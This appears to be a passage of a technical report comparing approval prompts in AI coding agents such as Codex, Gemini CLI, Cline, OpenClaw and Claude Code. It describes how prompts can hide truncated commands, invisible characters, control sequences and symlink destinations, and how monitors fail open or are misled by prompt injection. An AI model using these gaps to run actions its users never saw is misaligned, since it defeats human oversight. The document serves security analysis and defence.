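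Codex's wider approval for patches covers "these files" until the session ends, and Codex stores it separately for each path. If a user approves changes to two files, Codex doesn't prompt for a later patch to one of them, but it does prompt for a patch that also touches a third file. This approval is narrower than Claude Code's session approval, which covers file changes in general.

### What Codex shows for an MCP call

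The prompt for MCP tools started out as a single question. With *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers (#11787)*, dated 19 February 2026, OpenAI extended the question from its own apps to servers that users connect themselves. For the sample UPDATE, it would read roughly as follows:

```text
The supabase MCP server wants to run the tool "execute_sql",
which may modify or delete data. Allow this action?
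```

The question identifies the server, which Codex takes from the user's configuration. If the server supplies a title for the tool, the question shows that title instead of the tool's real name. The clause about risk comes from the server's annotations, so it is the same for every call to the tool. The question doesn't show the call's arguments, so this prompt is slightly better than a bare tool name and much worse than the shell prompt.

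Codex later added the tool call's arguments to the approval prompt. By the time of *fix(core): preserve tool_params for elicitations (#14769)*, probably in March 2026, the terminal could list them under the question, with one name and value per line. Codex also had prepared wording for some apps. For example, a call to create a calendar event produced the question "Allow Calendar to create an event?" with a line such as "Title: Roadmap review" below it.

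Codex used to replace arguments' original names with friendlier labels in the data that accompanied the approval request, so `calendar_id` became "Calendar". A correction kept the original names in that data and stored the labels separately, and users still saw "Calendar". If two arguments would have had the same label, Codex abandoned the prepared layout so that a prompt wouldn't show two identical labels with different values.

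The test data suggest that the prompt displayed at most three arguments and shortened long values. One test includes a fourth argument named `ignored_after_limit`, and another argument is a 133-character note described in its own text as long enough to be shortened. Three short arguments are enough for a calendar event, but many tools take more, and the one that matters may come fourth. OpenOxide mentions the Ctrl+A view for the approval panel, but it isn't clear whether that view worked for this form or revealed the missing arguments.

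Some users may not have seen this version of the prompt, because it depended on a feature switch. With the switch off, Codex used the older question, which did not list the arguments.

An approval could also cover more than the user was shown. canvrno-oai's *Add option to approve and remember MCP/Apps tool usage (#10584)* introduced a session-long approval in early 2026 that was tied to the server, the connector and the tool's name, but not to the arguments. Later code let users allow a tool once, for the session or permanently. A user could thus see three arguments, one of them shortened, and approve later calls to the same tool with any arguments.

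### Which MCP calls need approval in Codex

Before 19 February 2026, this approval check applied only to OpenAI's own apps, so a tool on a custom server could delete records without triggering the prompt. The February change extended the check to custom servers, but only for tools whose annotations indicated side effects.

Tools without annotations remained a problem. *add(core): arc_monitor (#13936)*, a change by Matin from about March 2026, included a condition that required approval only if a tool had annotations and they indicated a risk. In the normal `auto` mode, a tool with no annotations therefore ran without a prompt. This reverses the protocol's default, which is to treat such a tool as destructive. It also gave careless developers an advantage, because a delete tool caused prompts only if its server labelled it honestly.

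According to OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, Codex asks for approval if a tool is marked destructive, even if it is also marked read-only.

OpenAI added a mode called `writes` for MCP and connector tools in a release that Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) dates to 9 July 2026. The mode lets read-only tools run and stops the others for approval. Codex also requires approval for tools without annotations, according to Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026).

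| Code or mode | Marked destructive | Marked read-only | No annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom servers before 19 February 2026 | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| `auto` mode, about March 2026 | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| `writes` mode, version 0.144.0, 9 July 2026 | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt, according to Vaughan |

Vaughan's description doesn't match the March code for `auto` mode. OpenAI may have changed the rule in between, or Vaughan may have relied on the protocol's defaults. An April 2026 pull request (a proposed code change) concerned custom tools without usable annotations and might explain the difference, but it's unclear whether OpenAI merged it. In `auto` mode, an unlabelled tool may therefore run without prompting the user.

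Users can set approval modes themselves instead of depending on the labels. As of May 2026, OpenAI's configuration guide lists `auto`, `prompt` and `approve`, which can be set for a whole server or for one tool. Setting `tools.execute_sql.approval_mode` to `prompt` is the clearest way to get an approval prompt for that tool. In the March code, the exemption for sessions with full access applied only to `auto`, so the prompt should have appeared even in those sessions.

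The `approve` mode normally lets calls through. With Matin's change, if a tool's annotations indicated a risk, Codex first sent the call and parts of the conversation to a remote OpenAI safety monitor. The monitor could let the call run, block it, or have Codex ask the user.

One weakness of the check was that Codex ran the call without a prompt if the user wasn't signed in with a ChatGPT account and had no separate token, or if the service didn't respond within 30 seconds. This let work continue during an outage, but the check couldn't guarantee a prompt before a risky call.

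Second, when the monitor referred a call to the user, its explanation replaced the usual question. The user saw "Tool call needs your approval. Reason:" followed by a short explanation, such as a warning that the tool might contact an external system. The test's name suggests that Codex put the reason before the usual question, but the expected text contains only the reason. The question therefore no longer named the server and tool for the very calls that the monitor had flagged. Some Cursor users had a similar complaint about Auto-review.

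Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer, which the code calls the guardian. The guardian approves or denies the request, and the user normally sees no prompt. It receives the server's name, the tool's name and all the arguments, though Codex shortens very long text. The guardian therefore gets more information about an MCP call than a person reading the terminal prompt, which is hard to justify when that person can't open any details beyond those the panel offers.

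### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the terminal. According to its documentation, it shows the user details of the tool and its arguments, then asks for approval, before running a tool that can change files or run shell commands. Tools that only read data may run without a prompt.

The general rule clearly covers shell commands and file edits. Its coverage is less clear for web fetches, which change nothing on the user's computer, and for MCP tools, which may act on a remote service. An `execute_sql` call neither edits a local file nor runs a shell command, so the rule doesn't establish what its prompt contains. Gemini CLI probably asks for confirmation of such calls too, but it is safer to test this with a harmless query before relying on it.

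The best documented part of the display is the header for tool confirmations, which Google's *Making the terminal beautiful one pixel at a time* describes as staying visible during complicated interactions. Users can scroll through a long file edit without losing track of the action it belongs to. The header presumably identifies the tool, but it doesn't keep all the arguments in view, so a user could read it and still miss the end of a command.

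Google introduced the headers as part of a new display system. It's unclear how many lines of a command or diff the current version of Gemini CLI shows at first, or which key reveals the rest. Screenshots from before Google fixed the display of commands in 2025 aren't reliable evidence of either.

### Cline

Cline is available as an editor extension and as a terminal program. In the extension, the user approves each step in a panel beside the code. According to the supplier's setup guide for Ctxo, an MCP server for analysing a codebase, the agent in Cline proposes a call, the user approves it, the tool runs, and the agent reads the result. The guide also states that users always see which Ctxo tool ran and with what arguments.

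This suggests that Cline prints the arguments of an MCP call, and an independent comparison also rates its visibility as "High". But the description comes from a supplier and doesn't make clear whether users see the arguments before approving the call, or in what format. The "always" also has an exception in the same guide, where the supplier tells users they can safely approve all 14 of Ctxo's tools automatically because the tools only read data. Users who do this no longer check each call, though the arguments may still appear in the conversation afterwards.

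Cline users can let MCP tools run without clicking the Approve button. *ClineでMCPサーバのアクションをauto-approveする* (Qiita, June 2025), a Japanese guide written by a user, explains how. The user first turns on auto-approval for MCP servers in general, then for a particular tool, which can be done in the approval prompt, in the server's list of tools, or in a settings file.

The settings file lists tools by name, so an approval covers any arguments, as in the other clients. Requiring two switches gives some protection against approving a tool this widely by accident. After the guide appeared, Cline announced a new Auto-Approve Menu in version 3.35, so the controls may have moved.

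According to a copy of Cline's instructions to the model, Prompts Library's *Cline*, the model sets a value called `requires_approval` for each shell command. If auto-approval is on, this value determines whether the user must still explicitly approve the command. The model is supposed to set it to true for actions such as deleting files, installing software or using the network, and to false for safe ones such as reading files.

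This is a weaker check than a separate classifier, because the same model writes the command and judges its risk. A model that misunderstands a command will probably misjudge its risk too. A prompt injection could influence both the command and the value. Leaving auto-approval for commands off lets users read commands before they run.

### The database example in all three clients

Both arguments of the sample `execute_sql` call would fit within Codex's apparent limit of three, but the SQL might be too long to show in full. It has 67 characters, including line breaks, and Codex's tests show only that 133 characters were too many.

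The version without the WHERE condition has just 35 characters, so Codex might display all of it while cutting off the correct version. The developer could then notice that the statement ends after `SET plan = 'free'`. But if Codex cut off the correct version before the comparison sign, the developer couldn't tell whether the statement selected customers who logged in before 2024 or after.

| Client | Does a prompt appear? | Can the developer read the SQL first? |
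|---|---|---|
| Codex, 19 February 2026 | Only if annotations indicate side effects | No, not in the question |
| Codex, about March 2026, `auto` mode | Only if annotations indicate side effects | At least the beginning, if the feature switch is on |
| Codex 0.144.0, `writes` mode | Yes, unless the tool is marked read-only | Probably as in the row above |
| Gemini CLI | Probably | Not established for MCP tools |
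| Cline, tool not auto-approved | Yes | Probably |
| Cline, tool auto-approved | No | No |

Supabase's own question about destructive SQL would not have helped in Codex after a change in February 2026. Codex had previously told every server that it could display such questions. The change limited this to OpenAI's apps, which excluded a custom Supabase server. OpenAI may have restored the feature since then.

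As in Claude Code, the developer would get a better view of the SQL if the agent ran it through `psql`. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, so connecting to a remote database would probably need approval. The network prompt also offers to allow the host for the rest of the session. If the developer chooses that option while reading one statement, later statements could reach the same database without another network prompt.

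### Why prompts are harder to read in a terminal

A graphical window can put a long argument in its own scrolling box and keep the buttons below it. In a terminal, the approval prompt shares a grid of characters with the conversation and the output of earlier commands. In Codex's tests, the MCP approval form has 16 lines of 120 characters to fit the question, the arguments and up to four options, which probably explains the limits on arguments.

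When a command is wider than the window, the terminal continues it on the next line, and the user may mistake the continuation for a separate command. Codex marks the start of the command with a `$` and uses colours to help show its structure. On 28 July 2025, Codex's developers fixed a bug that wrapped long lines incorrectly.

A prompt can also be hard to notice. On the same day, easong-openai's *Fix approval workflow (#1696)* (2025) added a temporary solution to what the developer called the "invisible approvals problem". Codex began to print in the conversation any command that needed approval, followed by the user's decision. Users could then find the command even if the approval panel didn't show it properly.

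Codex CLI's current panel stays at the bottom of the screen and waits until Codex has finished writing its answer. This separates the panel from the running text, although it is still made of ordinary characters. Gemini CLI addresses the same problem with persistent headers at the top of the screen. Cline avoids most of the problem in VS Code, which provides real panels and scroll bars, but its terminal version has the same constraints as the other two.

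OpenCode, another open-source terminal agent, shows a description and the full text of each shell command, according to OpenOxide. For file edits, it shows the old and new versions side by side if the terminal is more than 120 characters wide. Otherwise, it combines them in one column so users don't have to read two narrow columns of broken lines. Ctrl+F opens the diff on the full screen.

Aider prints the command in bold above a short yes-or-no question. It pads the lines of a multi-line command to the same length so they form a visible block. Pressing Enter without typing an answer usually means yes, and so does Ctrl+D, which many terminal users press to leave a program. However, Aider's option for answering yes automatically doesn't approve shell commands.

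When several requests arrive at once, Codex queues them and shows one at a time. Ctrl+C refuses the current request and cancels all the others, so nothing in the queue runs without a decision. In OpenCode, choosing "Allow always" for one request can also approve others waiting in the same session, if the new rule covers them. For file edits, the rule usually covers every file, so a user can approve a queued edit before seeing its diff.

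## What happens when a command is too long or contains hidden text?

An approval prompt shows a copy of the command, and the client runs the original once the user approves. If the client shortens or alters only the copy, the user can approve text that never appeared on the screen. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on users' computers, had this fault before version 2026.5.18. Google fixed a related fault in Gemini CLI in July 2025.

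Users are less likely to notice that part of a command is hidden than to notice a collapsed view or a summary. They can tell from a closed arrow or a sentence in plain English that the arguments are somewhere else, but when they see a command in code type, they normally assume it is the whole command.

### Four causes

The simplest cause is a length limit. Suppose the agent at the online shop lists several hundred customer numbers in its UPDATE statement, then adds a final condition that excludes anyone with an unpaid invoice. If the prompt cuts the command off partway through the list, the developer can't tell whether the condition is there or whether a second statement follows.

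A prompt can also contain the whole command but leave part of it out of view, which happens easily in terminals with limited height. The user can still scroll to the rest, but it is a serious problem when nothing on the screen indicates that there is more.

Invisible and control characters can mislead users even in a short command. A zero-width space, for example, takes up no room on the screen, so two different file names can look identical. Terminals also interpret control sequences, which programs normally use to set colours or move the cursor. If an approval prompt passes such a sequence to the terminal, the sequence can change text that the client has already drawn.

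The last cause is that the client renders Markdown or other formatting instead of showing the exact characters. Rendering is useful in a description but wrong for a command, where every character can matter.

### OpenClaw's truncated commands

OpenClaw's approval dialog did not show very long commands in full. According to a February 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the dialog listed the command and its arguments, the working folder, the agent's identifier, the program's full path, and details of the host and its policy.

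Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces the OpenClaw project's advisory, GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9. OpenClaw showed the approver a shortened command but ran the full original once it was approved. The visible beginning could look harmless while the hidden part could contain further shell operations.

The fault affected OpenClaw installations with approvals turned on. An attacker needed an authenticated connection that could request a command on the host, so strangers on the internet couldn't exploit the fault. An agent following injected instructions could presumably also have made such a request, although the advisory doesn't cover this.

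How serious this was depends on who could request and approve commands. OpenClaw's April 2026 documentation, *Exec approvals*, describes callers as trusted operators and approvals as "not a per-user auth boundary", meaning that approvals weren't designed to protect one user from another. But a trusted operator still needs to see what an agent is about to run, and the shortened display didn't fully show it.

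The advisory became public on 28 May 2026, and the fault received a CVE record, CVE-2026-53829, on 12 June. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18* (2026) rates it 8.5 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS, a standard severity scale, and 8.0 on the older version. On 15 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record that lists no known exploitation.

VulnCheck classifies the fault as misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface, while GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists improper access control and incorrect authorization. Both descriptions fit, because OpenClaw showed only part of a command and then treated the user's approval as permission to run all of it.

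The advisory lists 2026.5.18 as the first stable release with the fix but doesn't describe the change. According to *CVE-2026-53829*, a page by the security company SecureLayer7, OpenClaw now refuses a request that is too long to display instead of shortening it. This would be a sensible fix, but the page is not a strong source because it credits the discovery to someone other than the two people named in the CVE record.

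SecureLayer7 also claims that approvers had no indication that more text followed. That may not be true of every release, since at least one version of OpenClaw added "[truncated]" when it shortened a command of about 20,000 characters. The advisory recommended that anyone who couldn't upgrade avoid approving unusually long commands.

### When the display and the arguments differ

OpenClaw had several related faults in early 2026 that did not depend on a length limit. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists three in which the text in the prompt did not match the arguments that ran:

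- Versions up to 2026.3.8 could show only an inner command while a different outer program ran it, according to OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv*. Version 2026.3.11 tied the approval to the exact arguments.
- The display removed spaces around an argument, but OpenClaw kept them when it ran the command. As OSV's *CVE-2026-32065* (2026) explains, the program that ran could therefore be different from the one the approver saw.
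- On Windows, the approval text could leave out arguments at the end of a command. This is the subject of OSV's *OpenClaw has Windows system.run approval mismatch on cmd.exe /c trailing arguments* (2026), published on 2 March.

Tying an approval to the exact arguments prevents the client from running a different command under the same approval. It doesn't help if the prompt shows only the beginning of the command being approved. OpenClaw began tying approvals to exact arguments in March and still had to fix its truncated display in May.

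### Invisible characters and control sequences

One of the two methods OpenClaw used to deal with special characters was to show them as codes. OpenClaw's *Security*, an undated code change numbered 43687, does this for invisible formatting characters in a command, so the user now sees a zero-width space as `\u{200B}`. The command itself doesn't change, so if the user approves it, the invisible character is still there when it runs.

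OpenClaw later extended this to line breaks and some characters that look like blank space, so a two-line command appears as one line with a code in the middle. This makes legitimate scripts harder to read, but it prevents a second line from going unnoticed.

OpenClaw instead strips terminal control sequences from tool titles, starting with version 2026.3.25. In versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, control sequences in titles sent through ACP, a protocol that connects agents with editors and other clients, could alter the approval prompt and the permission log, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026). OSV's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026) lists two medium severity scores, 4.3 and 5.3.

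The client can remove control sequences from a title without losing anything useful, because a title is only a label. If it removed characters from a displayed command, the approver would again see something other than what runs.

OpenClaw can also forward approval requests to chat services, where the user replies to allow or deny them. Because these services may interpret formatting, OpenClaw began sending commands as inline code or code blocks (*Exec approvals*, change 11937, undated). The project said this was for "safer approval scanning". A code font also makes similar characters easier to tell apart.

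OpenClaw deliberately masks passwords and access keys in the approval text, so SecureLayer7's claim that the approval text and the command are now always identical is too strong. Masking prevents the approver from checking which key the command will use, but the prompt may end up in a group chat, where showing the key to everyone would usually be worse.

### Google's fix to Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI had one fault in how it applied saved approvals and another in how it displayed commands. If a user allowed a harmless command for the rest of the session, Gemini CLI could treat a longer, harmful command as the same one and run it without a prompt. It still printed each command in the conversation, but it could leave out the harmful part, so the user might not find out even afterwards.

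Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and the security company Tracebit reported the problem two days later. According to Tracebit's *Research takeaway*, Google first gave the report a lower priority, then raised it on 23 July to P1/S1, which SecurityBrief Asia describes as Google's highest priority and severity. Google released the fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July.

Tracebit found that the same attempt now made the harmful command clearly visible, and that Gemini CLI asked the user to approve the additional programs in it. Google needed to make both changes, because without the approval prompt the user would have seen the whole command too late, and the prompt alone might still have hidden part of it.

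ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool* reports that the fixed version requires approval for "anything suspicious". Tracebit's description is narrower and more useful, because it is much harder for a client to decide what is suspicious than to check whether a command contains a program the user has not approved.

In its reply, Google emphasised sandboxing and said that users who work without a sandbox see a constant red warning. The sandbox was off by default when Tracebit tested the program, so the warning would have appeared in every session with default settings. A sandbox can limit the damage from a bad command, but it doesn't help users understand what they are approving. The warning doesn't help with that either, because it looks the same whether or not the next command is harmless.

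Tracebit also found that the mid-2025 versions of Codex and Claude did not appear vulnerable to this attack, partly because they analysed commands more thoroughly before comparing them with saved approvals. Both clients have since needed fixes to how they display commands.

### Is a misleading prompt a vulnerability?

In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx reported that injected text could make coding agents' approval dialogs misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Lies-in-the-Loop" Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes how the two vendors whose products they used responded. Anthropic acknowledged reports about Claude Code in August 2025 and classified them as informational. Microsoft acknowledged a report about Copilot Chat in October and later closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

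The Copilot report concerned Markdown formatting, which Copilot Chat did not clean up properly. Injected elements could therefore appear in ways that might mislead users "after approval", in the magazine's words. It is unclear whether the approval prompt itself was misleading or only what users saw after approving.

The magazine doesn't give either vendor's full reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for their position. An attacker first has to get harmful instructions to the model, and the user then has to approve the resulting command. If the approval prompt contains the complete command, the user has the information needed to refuse. Vendors also can't guarantee that everything a model writes is true, including descriptions like the one Claude Code shows above a shell command. If each false description counted as a vulnerability, vendors would have no obvious way to fix them all.

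The first part of that argument is weak because approval prompts exist partly for cases where a model has followed the wrong instructions. It makes little sense to discount a faulty prompt because the model was misled first. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for developers, recommends human approval as a protection against prompt injection. If vendors rely on approval prompts for that protection, they should treat serious faults in them as security problems.

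Vendors have also treated misleading displays as a security problem in other cases. OpenClaw issued a security advisory for its truncated display, and the CVE record lists the flaw under an established category for misleading interfaces. Google gave the Gemini CLI report its highest priority, although that report also involved commands running without approval. Anthropic itself described its April 2026 fix for commands that begin with a comment as closing a way to spoof the interface.

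The best test is probably whether the client displays the command accurately. If the full command is visible but the description above it is wrong, the prompt has a design weakness that careful users can overcome. If the client cuts off the command, hides characters in it or removes them through formatting, even a careful user can't make an informed decision. The vendor can also fix these display problems without judging whether any sentence is true. By this test, Anthropic's classification is easier to defend for false descriptions than for changes to how the command appears. Microsoft's decision is hard to defend if Markdown altered the prompt, but less so if it affected only the text that followed.

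### What each remedy costs

Clients can deal with long commands and hidden characters in several ways, all of which make some honest commands harder to read or run.

| Remedy | What the user gains | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything | The whole command is available before the decision | More reading, and the buttons or the tool's name may scroll away |
| Mark the cut | A clear sign that the text is incomplete | An extra step to open the rest, which people in a hurry may skip |
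| Refuse overlong commands | No approval of text the prompt can't display | Some legitimate commands fail, and the agent has to find another way |
| Escape special characters | Invisible characters and control sequences become readable codes | Clutter in names that use those characters for ordinary reasons |

Showing the full command is the best default for commands of ordinary length. The sample UPDATE has only three lines, so there is no good reason to cut it. If a script runs to several hundred lines, the user may scroll straight to the buttons without reading it. Claude Code avoids this in its list of recently blocked calls by allowing approval only when the whole call fits on the screen, but this means users can't approve long calls there.

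A mark showing where a command was cut works only if users can open the missing text before deciding whether to approve the command and can't mistake the mark for part of it. Three dots are a poor choice because they can occur in ordinary text. A label such as "1,200 more characters" is clearer and shows how much is missing.

Checkmarx's recommendations include reasonable length limits. Refusing an overlong command is safer than cutting it short, but the agent may then write the same instructions to a script file and ask to run that. The new prompt would show the short command that runs the script, but not the script's contents. The user would have to read the file separately, and the agent could change it between the approval and the run.

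OpenClaw partly addresses the last problem. When a command runs a script directly, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to that file, and it refuses to run the command if the file has changed since the user agreed. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't offer the approval. OpenClaw describes this as a best effort, because programs can load other files in ways it doesn't track. It also doesn't show the user the script's text, so the user should still open the file before approving the command.

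Escaping is least inconvenient for most people who write in English. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji use them too, so a harmless file name could appear full of codes. A client could show the readable name with the coded version below it, though that would make the prompt longer. The codes are still worth showing in commands, because a user who sees an unexpected one can ask the agent to retype the name before anything runs.

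## Does the path in the prompt match the file that is written?

An approval prompt can show a file path in full and still mislead the user about which file will change if the path includes a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another path. In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed that six coding agents mishandled such links: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed their products by then. Anthropic disputes that Claude Code was vulnerable, though the tool's terminal version now warns users about links.

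### Where a link leads

Suppose `config` in the online shop's project looks like a folder but is a link to the live shop's settings. A developer asks the agent to turn off customer emails in the test copy. The agent asks to edit `config/mail.json`, the developer agrees, and the live shop stops sending emails. This happens without an attacker, even though the prompt shows the path exactly as the model wrote it.

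The client let a write go outside the project, and the path it showed didn't reveal this. These are separate mistakes, and a client can make just one of them. If it writes outside the project without asking, there is no prompt to mislead the user. If it asks but shows only the link's name, the user can refuse the write but can't tell from the prompt that it would go outside the project.

A longer path doesn't necessarily help, because it can still run through the link:

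| Form of the path | What the prompt would show | Does it reveal the live shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the project | `config/mail.json` | No |
| Full path | `/home/dev/shop/config/mail.json` | No |
| Resolved path | `/srv/live-shop/config/mail.json` | Yes |

Only the resolved path, which the client gets by following every link, identifies the file that will change. Cursor's approval card for reading files outside the project shows a "full path", but it is unclear whether Cursor resolves links first.

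Clients can't simply refuse every link, because many developers depend on them. A commenter in Armor1AI's forum thread *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861* uses links to manage skills from different sources and to run several command-line agents. Git also stores links, so a project can contain links that the developer didn't create.

### What each vendor repaired

The table combines the vendors' notices with two press reports on the disclosure, ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* and The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026). The row on Claude Code's VS Code extension comes from a later Korean news report, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026).

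| Product | What the user saw before a repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option after the write | Language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | A diff with the link's path, or no request for approval | Version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | Fixed by the July 2026 disclosure |
| Augment | No dialog | None at disclosure |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | None at disclosure |
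| Claude Code, terminal | A prompt with the link's name | Now warns and shows the destination |
| Claude Code, VS Code extension | A prompt with a path relative to the project | Reportedly none in version 2.1.322 |

AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), bulletin 2026-047-AWS, on 23 June, two weeks before Wiz's disclosure. The bulletin describes CVE-2026-12958 as a missing check on links that lead outside the trusted workspace. The fault was in the language server, which runs Amazon Q's assistance inside several code editors. AWS fixed it in plugin versions 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors and 2.7.4 for Eclipse, and in version 1.94.0.0 of the AWS toolkit for Visual Studio. There is no workaround for older versions.

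The same bulletin covers a separate fault in language servers before 1.65.0, so a user who reads it quickly could update only to 1.65.0 instead of 1.69.0. Most users get 1.69.0 automatically, and reloading the editor triggers the update, but a company network that blocks automatic updates can leave the old version in place. AWS doesn't say whether the repaired version of Amazon Q asks users about writes outside the project or blocks them.

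Accounts differ on whether Cursor asked for approval before writing to a file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor tried to resolve a path before writing to it, and if that failed, it wrote to the unresolved path without approval. According to ITPro, Cursor showed a diff with the link's path, then wrote to the linked file after the user clicked Accept.

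Both accounts can be true, because a user who accepts a diff is judging the new text, and the missing approval was for writing outside the project. The Hacker News also notes that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs, which may have found different routes to the same fault. The fault's score in the record is a critical 9.3 out of 10, which makes more sense for a write without approval than for a misleading diff.

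Cursor fixed this fault in version 3.0, which came out before version 3.5 (22 May), so users who kept Cursor up to date had the fix before the record was published on 25 June. The fault is separate from the missing MCP arguments in later versions. The record lists the version that fixed the write but doesn't cover what the prompt shows now.

Google treated the issue reported in Antigravity as a vulnerability, but its CVE number was still pending in July. The press reports don't describe the repaired dialog.

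Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's reports but then stopped responding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. It is unclear whether either has since fixed the fault. Wu and Wang (2026) announced Windsurf's successor, Devin Desktop, in *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* on 2 June, five weeks before the disclosure. A user who looks only for a Windsurf update could miss a fix released under the new name.

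Preview release notes from Cognition, the company behind Devin Desktop, describe a related change on 2 December 2026. The local agent can now show an approval prompt to add another folder to the session. This helps when the agent has identified a file it needs elsewhere, but the entry doesn't mention links, so it isn't evidence of a fix.

### Approval before the write and undo after it

Windsurf saved the change before it showed Accept and Reject buttons, which looked like an approval prompt. Amazon Q also wrote first and then offered Undo, as VS Code's Copilot agent did in 2025. In Wiz's test, Augment had neither kind of control and read a file of credentials outside the project without showing a dialog.

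Undo is a reasonable control for ordinary source code. The user can read the finished diff, Git usually has the earlier version, and nothing uses the new code until someone runs it. Undo is much weaker when a link leads outside the project. Another program may read the changed file within seconds, as the live shop would in the example, and rejecting the edit afterwards won't reverse what that program did. Undo also doesn't help if the agent has read a private file.

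Claude Code and Antigravity asked for permission before writing, and Cursor wrote after the user accepted the diff, at least in the cases the press describes. Users could have stopped these writes if the prompt had named the right file, so resolving the path fixes the prompt. Windsurf's old buttons appeared after the write, so resolving the path there would only have told users what had already happened.

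By autumn 2026, Devin Desktop no longer showed its review controls by default. Releasebot's *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* records that "agent diff zones" were off, so the agent's edits went directly into files. Users can turn the zones back on, but the entry doesn't make clear whether edits then wait for the user's answer.

Buttons labelled Accept and Reject may approve an edit before it is written to the file, or only offer to undo it afterwards. To find out which, a user can ask the agent to change a word in a harmless file, then open that file in another program before clicking either button. If the new word is already there, the buttons only offer undo.

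### Claude Code's warning

Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a symbolic-link warning as routine hardening before it received Wiz's private report. Forkast, a news site, reports that version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, added the warning. Anthropic's *Changelog* doesn't mention the warning under that version, so the date depends on the company's statement. Release notes often leave out small changes, so the omission doesn't prove the statement wrong.

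Other accounts suggest a later date. ITPro places the warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings and says versions from 2.1.173 resolve links. According to 송, research in May by the security company Adversa AI found that Claude Code's terminal version asked for approval but showed only the link's path. Adversa says Anthropic rejected its report as out of scope and quietly strengthened the prompt a few weeks later.

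Anthropic may have added a warning for some writes in February and extended it later, but there is no public record of this. Adversa's research involved copying a file through a link, which may have used a different prompt from an ordinary edit. The safest assumption is that versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links in the terminal, and that earlier versions may not do so for every kind of write.

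송 reports a researcher's claim that version 2.1.322 of the VS Code extension still showed only a path relative to the project, months after the terminal version had changed. The researcher tested it with a new file in a folder that looked like part of the project but led outside it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", not as a vulnerability. The claim comes from one researcher through the press, but it is specific enough for users of the extension to check.

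The extension now starts in auto mode, so the reported fault matters most to people who switched to Manual mode to review each edit themselves.

### Did the user consent?

Anthropic's main argument is that Wiz's scenario was outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to resist. The user chose to trust the folder when the session started and then approved the edit, so on this view the user is responsible for the result.

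A company could reasonably decide that its client can't make a hostile project safe to work in, because such a project can harm a developer in many ways that an accurate path would not prevent. If the developer approves `npm test`, for example, the project's own code runs, and the prompt shows only the short command that starts it.

The position seems older than Wiz's report. A commenter in Armor1AI's thread says Anthropic had excluded a similar finding the previous August, and quotes a disclosure policy that ruled out using symbolic links to bypass permission prompts. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the researcher in 송's report found no such exclusion in the public programme guidelines. They may have read different policies, or the same one at different times.

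However, Anthropic has accepted other reports about links. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes a low-severity flaw in which Claude Code could access a file through a link even though a rule denied it access. GCVE's *GHSA vp62 r36r 9xqp* describes another flaw, in which Claude Code could write through a link to a location outside the project without prompting the user. Intruder, a security company, lists version 2.1.64 as the first with a fix for this second flaw.

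Anthropic therefore appears to treat a missing prompt as a vulnerability, but not a prompt with the wrong path. This distinction makes it clear which reports to accept, but it makes less sense to a user, because in both cases the agent changes a file the user never agreed to change. For example, a person who approves an edit to `config/mail.json` in a test project hasn't approved an edit to the live shop.

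Trusting a folder evidently doesn't mean consenting to every write, since Claude Code still asks about edits in Manual mode after the user has trusted the folder. The folder's contents can also change after the user trusts it. If someone takes over a colleague's account and puts a link in a shared project, the developer receives the link the next time they synchronise the files.

In November, according to the researcher, Anthropic went further and replied that the approval prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details inside it were not part of the security control. This is the weakest version of the argument, because if the details don't matter, the user is approving an edit without knowing which one. The researcher asked why Claude Code requests any approval for links that lead outside the folder if opening the folder already means trusting them.

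In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the prompt named only the harmless-looking file, even though the model had identified the real target in its reasoning. A client still shouldn't depend on the model to notice a symbolic link. It can resolve the path itself, as Claude Code now does in the terminal.

Calling the change routine hardening leaves Claude Code administrators without a CVE record to tell them which versions to replace. Cursor and Amazon Q users have a CVE record for this fault, but Claude Code users have to rely on release notes that don't appear to mention the February warning.

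### What a repaired prompt displays

Claude Code's terminal version resolves the link before it asks, shows the actual destination and warns if that lies outside the trusted folders. For the shop's email settings, a prompt of this kind might read as follows (the wording is invented):

```text
Edit config/mail.json
Actual file: /srv/live-shop/config/mail.json
Warning: this file is outside the project.
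```

The first line helps the developer recognise the request, and the second identifies the file. The warning matters because few people compare two long paths every time. If the client showed it for every link, even harmless ones within the project, developers would soon stop reading it.

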